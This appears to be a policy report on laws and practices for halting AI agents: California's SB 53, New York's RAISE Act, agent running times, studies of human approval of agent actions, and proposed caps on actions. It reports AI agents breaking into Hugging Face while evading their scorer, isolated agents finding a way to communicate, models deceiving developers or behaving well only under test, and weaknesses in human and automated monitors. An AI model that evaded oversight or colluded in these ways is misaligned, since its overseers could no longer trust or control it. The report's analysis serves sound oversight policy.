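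If a large developer does include a shutdown procedure in its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has only just reached the revenue threshold. This is the closest the law comes to requiring shutdowns, and the developer writes the procedure itself, as it would have under SB 1047. The developer can later remove the procedure if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

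A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
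- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As in SB 1047, the definition refers to supervision. It includes incidents in which a model with "no meaningful human oversight" carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime, such as theft or murder, if a person did it, and incidents in which a model evades its developer's or user's control.

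This list may not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Unless somebody was hurt or the damage reached a billion dollars, only the fourth item could apply. Perez writes that the agents tried to evade the automated program that scored them, which might count as deceiving the developer. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exception probably doesn't apply. It is harder to say whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side, and a company deciding whether to file a report would have an incentive to conclude that it didn't.

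If the overnight hospital agent from the Korean example doubled doses and injured a patient, SB 53 would require the model's developer to report the incident only if the error amounted to a "loss of control", which the law does not define. The hospital and the company that sold the agent would not have to report it under SB 53, because the duty falls on frontier developers. Even a report within 24 hours would arrive after the night shift had ended.

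In the preamble to SB 53, legislators wrote that reporting would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services can receive, review and pass on reports, but it cannot order a company to stop. The attorney general can sue for penalties, and the state might still ask a court to halt a dangerous system under other laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

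New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This prohibition would have blocked a release, but it would not have required developers to be able to halt a model already in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the New York bill because of the prohibition, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that it offered recourse against companies that failed to protect the public.

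New York later dropped the prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and objected that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the earlier version and copies much of SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

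New York kept a shorter deadline, requiring a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has the power to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. That power could let New York update its requirements faster than California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version does not require outside audits, so no independent auditor has to check that a developer's emergency procedures work. The table's maximum penalties for New York come from BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

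| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of shutdown | Required before training | Not required | Not required |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Prohibited in the 2025 bill, dropped in 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
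| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Perez finds that state AI laws in general follow the same pattern, imposing duties to report, assess or disclose without giving anyone the power to interrupt a running system.

In 2025, California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. These laws also rely on disclosure. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and must have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In long conversations, the chatbot must remind users at least every three hours that it is not human. California requires the reminder only for users the operator knows to be minors, and requires the chatbot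 to suggest a break as well. The chatbot can continue even if the user ignores the reminder.

### Voluntary promises and the federal order

AI companies had discussed stopping their own systems before SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk. A 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit and colleagues included "interruptibility and maintaining control" among its seven recommended practices for agents. It presented the practices as a starting point, along with questions to answer before turning them into formal rules. SB 1047 would have made one form of interruptibility compulsory but left many of those questions, such as how fast a shutdown must be, to each developer.

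At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a broader promise to define the level of risk each considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The promise mainly concerns whether to build and release a model, but one could read "deploy" to include keeping a model in service. A company that discovered an intolerable risk after release would then have to withdraw the model. The commitments set no deadline for a withdrawal and no procedure for agents in the middle of a task, and no regulator enforces them. In California, SB 53 now gives such promises some legal force if a large developer repeats them in its published framework.

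The federal government has also relied mostly on developers' consent. Executive Order 14,409, from early June 2026, recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but lets developers decide whether to give the government access before a release. Perez points to a clause stating that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order also does not specify who may halt a model after its release.

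Voluntary arrangements can still delay a product. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to work with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, and by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements with its successor. In June 2026 OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. That month's directive to Anthropic was an export-control measure and was not based on the executive order either.

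The order's only firm measure against harmful activity already under way is an instruction to the attorney general to prioritise criminal cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally. Prosecutors could bring such a case against a person who sends an agent to steal data. It would be much harder to bring one against a company whose agents broke in without being told to, because the main federal hacking offences require intent or knowledge. Any prosecution would also begin after the break-in, when the harmful activity might already be over.

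## How long AI agents run, and how well people supervise them

Most of the time, an AI agent works for about a minute before it hands control back to a person. A small number run for hours or days, and the longest runs tend to have the least supervision. When people have to approve an agent's actions one by one, they often let dangerous ones through. In one experiment, testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Some companies limit how long agents can run in their products, but customers can usually change the limit.

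### How long agents run

Almost all the measurements come from agents that write software, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, from one week in June 2026. It divided each session into turns, which begin when the user gives an instruction and end when the agent finishes responding. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and nine out of ten took less than about six and a half minutes. The mean was also about six and a half minutes, so a few very long turns must account for much of the total running time.

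Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a similar pattern for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were learning to trust the agent with more, and that the models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

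*AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics company Jellyfish Research, reports that about one in a thousand of its customers' Claude Code runs in spring 2026 lasted 94 minutes or more. These figures include time spent waiting. One run lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated testing process to finish. Even so, a one-hour limit would have interrupted fewer than 1% of the runs in either set of Claude Code data.

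When one person uses several agents at once, their combined running time can exceed 24 hours a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the daily running time of all the agents each OpenAI employee used in Codex, the company's coding agent. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, and had grown by nearly 88% since early April. More than a quarter of the employees had five or more agents running at once at some point that week, while about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once.

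OpenAI's employees know the product well and can use it without limit, so their use probably shows what heavy use elsewhere will look like. The totals leave out agents that a script starts without any interaction, which are the least likely to have a person watching.

Some companies report much longer runs. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* quotes an executive at Monks, a marketing agency, as saying that its coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. The agents split up the work and checked each other's code against requirements staff had written beforehand. This is the company's account of its own agents, and it's hard to know how closely anyone looked for mistakes. Some of the agency's clients want a registry of every agent, with a way to turn each one off and track its spending.

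None of these figures exactly measures how long agents run unsupervised, because a user may watch the screen throughout a ten-minute turn or leave the room during a two-minute one. Jellyfish Research tried to estimate supervision from the share of each turn in which the user was active. Among the shortest 90% of turns, 9% had a user who was active for 30% of the time or less, compared with 83% among the longest 0.1%.

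### Why METR's time horizon is not running time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure called the time horizon. It is how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly five hours. The model's own running time can be much shorter or longer than a person's. The model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, because it reads and writes much faster than a person. It might also spend three hours on a task that needs five minutes of human effort, if it has to wait for another program.

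When Anthropic made this comparison, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The company warns against comparing that figure with METR's five hours, because METR tests what a model can do with no human interaction and no real consequences. In ordinary use, the agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

The time an agent runs is easy to confuse with the time a person would need for the same task. Jellyfish Research extrapolates from METR's trend, which is in human working time, to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. Several of OpenAI's figures are also in human working time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. By October, agents could complete 46% of OpenAI's research assignments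 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

A legislator who confused running time with time horizon could write a very different law from the one intended. A four-hour limit on running time would allow an agent to do a week of human work, whereas the same limit on time horizon would ban the more capable models, however briefly they ran.

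### How people supervise agents in practice

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually and interrupt it more often. Claude Code originally asked the user before each action by default. In Anthropic's data, people who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to interrupting around 9%.

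Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching and step in when it matters. That's plausible, but users don't always interrupt for safety reasons. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

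The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This is useful, but it works only when the model detects that it is unsure. The wholesaler's agent, which ordered cases instead of jars, would not have asked because it would not have detected any uncertainty.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The model that classified the actions tended to mark human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Restricted permissions also don't give anyone a way to stop an agent, so the 80% doesn't measure how many of these agents someone could have halted mid-task.

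Many users have stopped reviewing actions at all. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approved 97% of the requests that Claude Code showed them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because people would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were harmless. But other evidence also suggests careless oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners adjusted their oversight to time pressure as well as to the risk of the task, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble working out afterwards how a mistake had happened.

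*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, usually to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to make a decision. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script with a routine name. The user sees one short command, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

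### Whether people catch dangerous actions

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which Perez cites. He argued that people are largely unable to do the supervising the policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because an official is nominally in charge. Those policies mostly concerned algorithms that advise an official on a decision. An agent can ask for dozens of decisions in an hour, so the problem is likely to be worse with agents.

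In the experiment with the dangerous commands, which Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which aspect of their behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests.

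Anthropic put the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers refused six commands that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

These results come from a company explaining why it had made the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Only a very large error in the study could make 13.6% look like adequate supervision.

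In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, such as ones involving email and payments, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action. A second group relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

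The group that set rules did worst. It blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

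The number of rules implies that the group had 35 members, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. They blocked about 40% of these, and the people asked to approve every action blocked about 60%. Both rates are far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that unwanted actions made up more than a third of what Yan's participants saw, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's participants also had only 18 decisions to make, about familiar things like payments rather than code. Real supervision is closer to Anthropic's experiment in one important respect, because almost everything the agent asks for is fine.

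Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a response grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the agents' code was piling up.

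Better code could explain part of this, since the agents improved during the study and the study did not directly measure the quality of their work. But the proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it.

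If reviewers' attention is limited, a rule that requires more oversight can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is likely to be clicking "approve" without reading. The paper's results come from modelling, not a study of people, but the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the argument well.

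### Whether better design helps

The usual reply is that these studies show people failing at one kind of oversight, approving a stream of small requests, and that people can supervise well if the task is designed for them. Anthropic drew this conclusion in February and advised lawmakers not to require approval of every action. It argued that this would add friction without necessarily improving safety, and that a person should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because approvals slow its product down, but its evidence still counts against requiring a person to approve every action.

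Some evidence suggests that people examine larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. The higher figure shows that people read plans, though they may not read the fortieth request to run a command. It doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger in a plan, because someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another way of doing the job.

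An automated check can take over most of the small decisions. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the check by attacking it, and the check still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic strengthened it.

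Inside Anthropic, the automated check stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units and wipe out training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A program makes the decision, however, so the check isn't human oversight. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

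Reducing the number of requests is not enough on its own. The rules in Yan's experiment cut them from 18 to about 11 per person, but protection got worse. Other proposals include showing the consequences of an action in plain terms, confirming the goal before work starts, and making mistakes easier to undo. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. These ideas are sensible, but they come from interviews, surveys and observation, and those studies have not yet shown that the measures help people catch more dangerous actions.

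The most promising option may be to ask people only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In one in ten of the Copilot sessions that Liu and colleagues studied, the agent used tools more than about 111 times. If 0.8% of those uses were irreversible, a session of that length would produce about one request, which a person might read. The share would be much higher for an agent whose job is to send emails or place orders. The wholesaler's manager, for example, would have faced up to thirty requests in an hour, all of which would have looked fairly normal.

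### Existing limits on running time

In the AI laws of the EU, South Korea, China, Vietnam, California and New York, the provisions on oversight and stopping do not limit how long an agent may run before a person reviews its work. The closest binding rule for software is the EU's cap on how many times a trading algorithm may repeat its strategy. That rule predates today's AI agents, but an investment firm that let an agent trade would presumably have to set such a cap too. Time limits for vehicles and weapons apply to particular machines and would not cover an agent that works through email and a web browser.

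Companies have built limits into their products. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes those for Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents automatically on software projects. By default, the service ends a run after the agent has worked for 20 minutes. The project's owner can change this limit, for example to two hours. A separate setting, "stop-after", prevents the workflow from running after a chosen date or period, such as 48 hours. The service checks this setting just before starting the agent, so it would not interrupt one already working.

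The 20-minute limit is simpler than a train's alerter because it ends the run whether or not anyone is watching, while an alerter lets the driver respond and carry on. The limit is also long compared with ordinary use, since nine out of ten Copilot turns finish in about a third of that time.

GitHub also limits how agents can start other agents. By default, a workflow may assign work to only one further agent. Without such a limit, if one agent started three others and each new agent did the same, the fifth round alone would add 3⁵ = 243 agents. GitHub also imposes a ten-second delay between assignments, which users cannot turn off. The owner can require a person's approval for sensitive steps.

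Most of these settings protect customers from their own mistakes, and customers in a hurry can loosen them. GitHub can also limit how often each person starts a workflow, but by default the limit exempts people who can change the project, and they are probably the most likely to start many agents. A law could turn such defaults into minimum requirements, but lawmakers would first have to decide what to count.

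### A limit on the number of actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes counting an agent's actions. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly concerned with agents that could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. Osogami argues that legal thresholds based on training computation, such as the EU AI Act's, miss abilities that come from inference, the computation a model does when it is running. Limiting inference directly is also difficult, because many copies can work in parallel and one run can save its results for another to use.

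Osogami also rejects monitoring the world for dangerous conditions, because nobody can list every condition that might lead to a catastrophe. Actions are easier to observe. Developers can rule out actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and the remaining danger comes from long combinations of individually harmless actions.

The proposal would let agents act independently for longer as evidence accumulates. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries a very low risk, a regulator can accept sequences of T actions as low-risk. Once those have a good record too, the limit can rise again. A company would submit three things to the regulator:

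- a list of the actions its agent may take independently
- an "autonomy limit", which is the longest sequence of actions allowed before a person must intervene
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

Nobody can test every sequence of actions. An agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ sequences of twenty, so a regulator would have to judge from a sample. The method also assumes that risk increases gradually with the length of a sequence, but a harmful plan that needs 500 steps might look harmless for the first 499. Osogami acknowledges that an agent may recognise a test and behave well until later, which would undermine the evidence the proposal relies on. A short limit would still restrict what such an agent could do before somebody checked its work.

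The definition of an action matters even more. Running a script might count as one action even if the script sends 400 orders. Osogami would have developers define actions and how to count them. This gives developers an incentive to choose large units, although a regulator could reject the definition. Osogami also argues that an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too varied for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. Applied strictly, that would rule out most current coding agents, because an agent that can write and run its own code can do almost anything a computer can.

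The proposal would slow the spread of more independent agents, as Osogami intends. Its weakest part is enforcement. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, but it would be safer for the surrounding program to keep the count, since the model does not need to be able to change it.

### What a cap should count

A limit on the running time of each agent is easy to get around, even by accident. If a law required every agent to halt after 24 hours, a company could still run 1,000 agents for ten hours each. Together they would work 10,000 agent-hours, more than a year of continuous running by one agent. The heaviest users at OpenAI, with about 71 agent-hours a day, could also comply without changing anything. A company could also halt one agent after 23 hours and have another continue from its notes.

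A cap on the total hours of all the agents working on a task could still let a thousand agents each do a typical piece of work. If 1,000 agents shared 24 hours, each would have 86 seconds, which is longer than the median Copilot turn. Any limit in hours also becomes looser as models get faster. Anthropic mentions a mode in which a model produces output 2.5 times as fast as normal, so an hour in that mode could produce up to two and a half hours' worth of normal output.

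Counting steps solves the problem of speed, but it gives reading a file the same weight as deleting it. At the wholesaler, a few hundred harmless stock checks could use up the allowance before the agent had ordered anything. Failures would also use it up. Liu and colleagues found that tools failed in 9% of turns, and that the agent often retried several times afterwards. Halting an agent stuck like this does little harm, but a company whose agents keep halting for trivial reasons will ask for a higher cap.

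A spending cap could apply to the cost of running the agent or to the money the agent spends. The cost of running agents is easy to measure because the model's provider bills for it, and one cap can cover all the agents that share an account. But this cost varies widely between users and changes fast. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers spent a median of $2,400 a day on coding agents in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth spent at least $23,000. A cap that suited September would have been too low a month later. A cap on running costs also wouldn't protect the wholesaler, whose agent could order 9,600 jars of jam while using a few dollars' worth of computing. A cap on the value of orders would, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting records.

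Counting irreversible or otherwise consequential actions comes closest to limiting the harm itself. Osogami would let regulators count only actions with tangible effects. Someone has to decide which actions those are, and software can do only part of the sorting. Yan had a model label 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do, such as send, delete or spend. The model matched human labels on the main kind of action for 90% of the tools, but got the complete set right for only 69%. A cap on irreversible actions also misses an agent that copies private records, because reading records doesn't alter them.

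| What the cap counts | What it would do at the wholesaler | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per agent | Halt the agent at a fixed time, whatever it has done | Many agents at once; faster models |
| Total agent-hours | Include the second agent's time | A short burst by many agents |
| Steps | Possibly halt it during harmless stock checks | One step that runs a large script |
| Cost of computing | Probably nothing | Cheap but damaging actions |
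| Money the agent spends | Halt it once orders reach a set value | Damage that costs the agent nothing |
| Irreversible actions | Halt it after a set number of orders | Actions that somebody has labelled wrongly; copying of private data |

The best choice for most agents is probably a cap on consequential actions, shared by every agent working on the same task, with a limit on total agent-hours as a backup. The wholesaler's agent placed about one wrong order every two minutes. With a cap of ten, it would have halted around 1:20 instead of running until 2:00. If the second agent had had its own cap of ten, the two agents could have placed twenty orders between them.

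A shared cap requires somebody to know which agents are working together. The company that runs the agents' programs may know this, but the model's provider often doesn't. Anthropic says it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one agent's session, let alone link several agents. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that begin to cooperate by chance. OpenAI had a version of this problem in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. Under separate caps, their work would have counted as unrelated tasks.

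Every cap also depends on a person, who must decide whether the agent may continue. If the wholesaler's manager gets a message at twenty past one with only a request to continue, the manager will probably say yes. A list of the ten orders, each for hundreds of cases, would give the manager a much better chance of noticing the mistake. If the manager is asleep and nobody answers, the agent stays halted until morning.

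## What AI policy dealt with instead, and why

Most AI rules don't give anyone the power or duty to stop a running system. American legislators have mainly written bills about deepfakes, chatbots, automated decisions and the government's own use of AI. Some of the reasons for this focus are documented in the dates and texts of the laws, while others are inferred.

### Seven instruments out of forty

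Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. They include laws from the EU, the United States, China, South Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements, technical standards and the policies of four AI companies. Perez left out bans on particular outputs, such as Michigan's law on intimate deepfakes, and laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes and employment discrimination law.

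Some of the laws the survey excludes can be used to stop an AI system. Texas, for example, must suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. The EU's cap on trading algorithms would presumably fall outside the survey too. The survey therefore covers only what lawmakers have done about AI specifically.

Perez counted an instrument as having a binding stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or made companies build in the means to do so. Seven instruments met this definition: the EU AI Act, South Korea's two framework acts, China's measures of 2023 and 2026, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

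Seven of 40 slightly overstates how rare these rules are, because thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one entry would give seven of 28. But the California law barely belongs among the seven. It applies when a company licenses out a generative AI system and the customer modifies it so that it can no longer mark its content as AI-made. The company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this, and the customer must stop using the system. Everyone else can keep using it, and the law would not stop an agent that was deleting records.

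Only the EU AI Act, South Korea's 2020 act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system while it is running, and in the EU only companies can use the stop button. The other four instruments with binding requirements provide for cutting off a service or a customer's use of it. The remaining 33 either do not address halting or do so without legal force.

In a survey of forty instruments, Perez recorded who can order a halt and what the order would stop, but not how long a system may run before a person reviews its work. The survey is therefore not evidence that all forty lack a time limit.

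### What legislators wrote about

American state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Sixty-seven of the new laws restricted deepfakes. Only 28 placed requirements on private companies, and most of those covered a single industry or use.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers a narrower group of 210 bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. It excludes bills on criminal law and elections, which removes many deepfake bills.

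| Subject of the bill | Share of bills, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated decisions and high-risk AI | 11.7% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| Task forces | 7.5% |
| Investment | 5.9% |
| Transparency | 5.9% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |
| Eight other subjects | 0.4% to 2.5% each |

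No category covers agents, running time or shutdown, but a bill on AI safety or frontier models could address any of them. Gluck and colleagues mention agents only as an emerging question for 2026.

Counts like these depend heavily on how each source sorts the bills, so the ranking of topics is more reliable than any single number. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, lists 223 bills on the public sector, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on transparency and labelling, 72 on child safety, and 64 on biometrics and deepfakes. The last figure is lower than the number of deepfake laws MultiState says were passed in the same year, so the two sources must define the subject differently.

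State legislators turned to chatbots in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and passed 14, in six states under Democratic control and eight under Republican control. At least six new laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to passing a law on frontier models, which would add yearly outside audits to rules like those California and New York already have.

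Legislators were willing to halt data centre construction. Dozens of cities had paused it by July, and the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed moratorium bills, although Maine's was vetoed.

The PAUSE Act, a California chatbot bill that did not become law, would have imposed something close to a limit on unsupervised running. As Perez describes it, if a user showed a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote and decided what to do.

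Congress has passed very little on AI. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills up to early August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent. Steptoe lists 37 bills as restrictions on developers and deployers. Twelve mainly concern chatbots, and nine concern exports, investment or foreign technology, mostly involving China. Two, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let an official order a developer to halt a model. The one bill named after agents, the AI AGENT Act, is mainly meant to open large online platforms to agents by requiring the platforms to let them act on their users' behalf, though it also includes privacy and registration rules.

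### Timing and reported harms

The EU AI Act's dates support the explanation that lawmakers were thinking of systems that produce content. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when, as Perez recounts, the main worries were biased classifications, toxic language and confident falsehoods. These can do serious harm, but usually only after a person reads, believes or acts on the output. An agent can act on its own false output, for instance by deleting the wrong file. China's 2023 measures show the same concern with content more clearly, since their duty to stop begins with the discovery of illegal material.

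Timing explains the rest of the record less well. EU experts included a stop button in their 2019 checklist, South Korea legislated for an emergency shutdown in 2020, and California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, so legislators were able to consider stopping an AI system before agents were common. State legislatures were still concentrating on chatbots in 2026, when programmers were running millions of agent sessions a week.

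Reported harms probably explain the American bills better. In the incident reports that Perez studied, deepfakes, defamation, biased classification and misinformation predominate, and only about a tenth involve agentic systems, a group that includes vehicles and robots. The reports are not a representative sample, because a deepfake is public almost by definition, while a company may tell nobody that its agent wiped its database. Legislators who relied on reported cases would have seen the same imbalance.

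Neither Perez nor the trackers asked legislators whether these reports determined what they worked on, so the link is an inference, but the timing fits. Wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT began to attract attention in the second half of 2025, and the wave of chatbot laws came in the first half of 2026. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They may already have been drafting the bill, so the two-day gap is weak evidence that the disclosure prompted it.

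### Rules for products, and rules for supervisors

EU legislators modelled much of the AI Act on product safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product before selling it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this method assumes a system with clear boundaries, whose risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent's risks can change whenever it gets a new tool or a new task. For example, some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, but that assessment may soon be out of date if the system is an agent.

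The rules for the largest models also follow the stages of development. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the computing threshold. Under the Code of Practice, it then reports its test results and safeguards around the time of release. The rules require no similar notice when a customer starts a three-day run on that model a year later.

AI companies' own policies also emphasize development and release. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company responds to an unacceptable risk by withholding a model from release, and Perez finds nothing in the framework about models already in service. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

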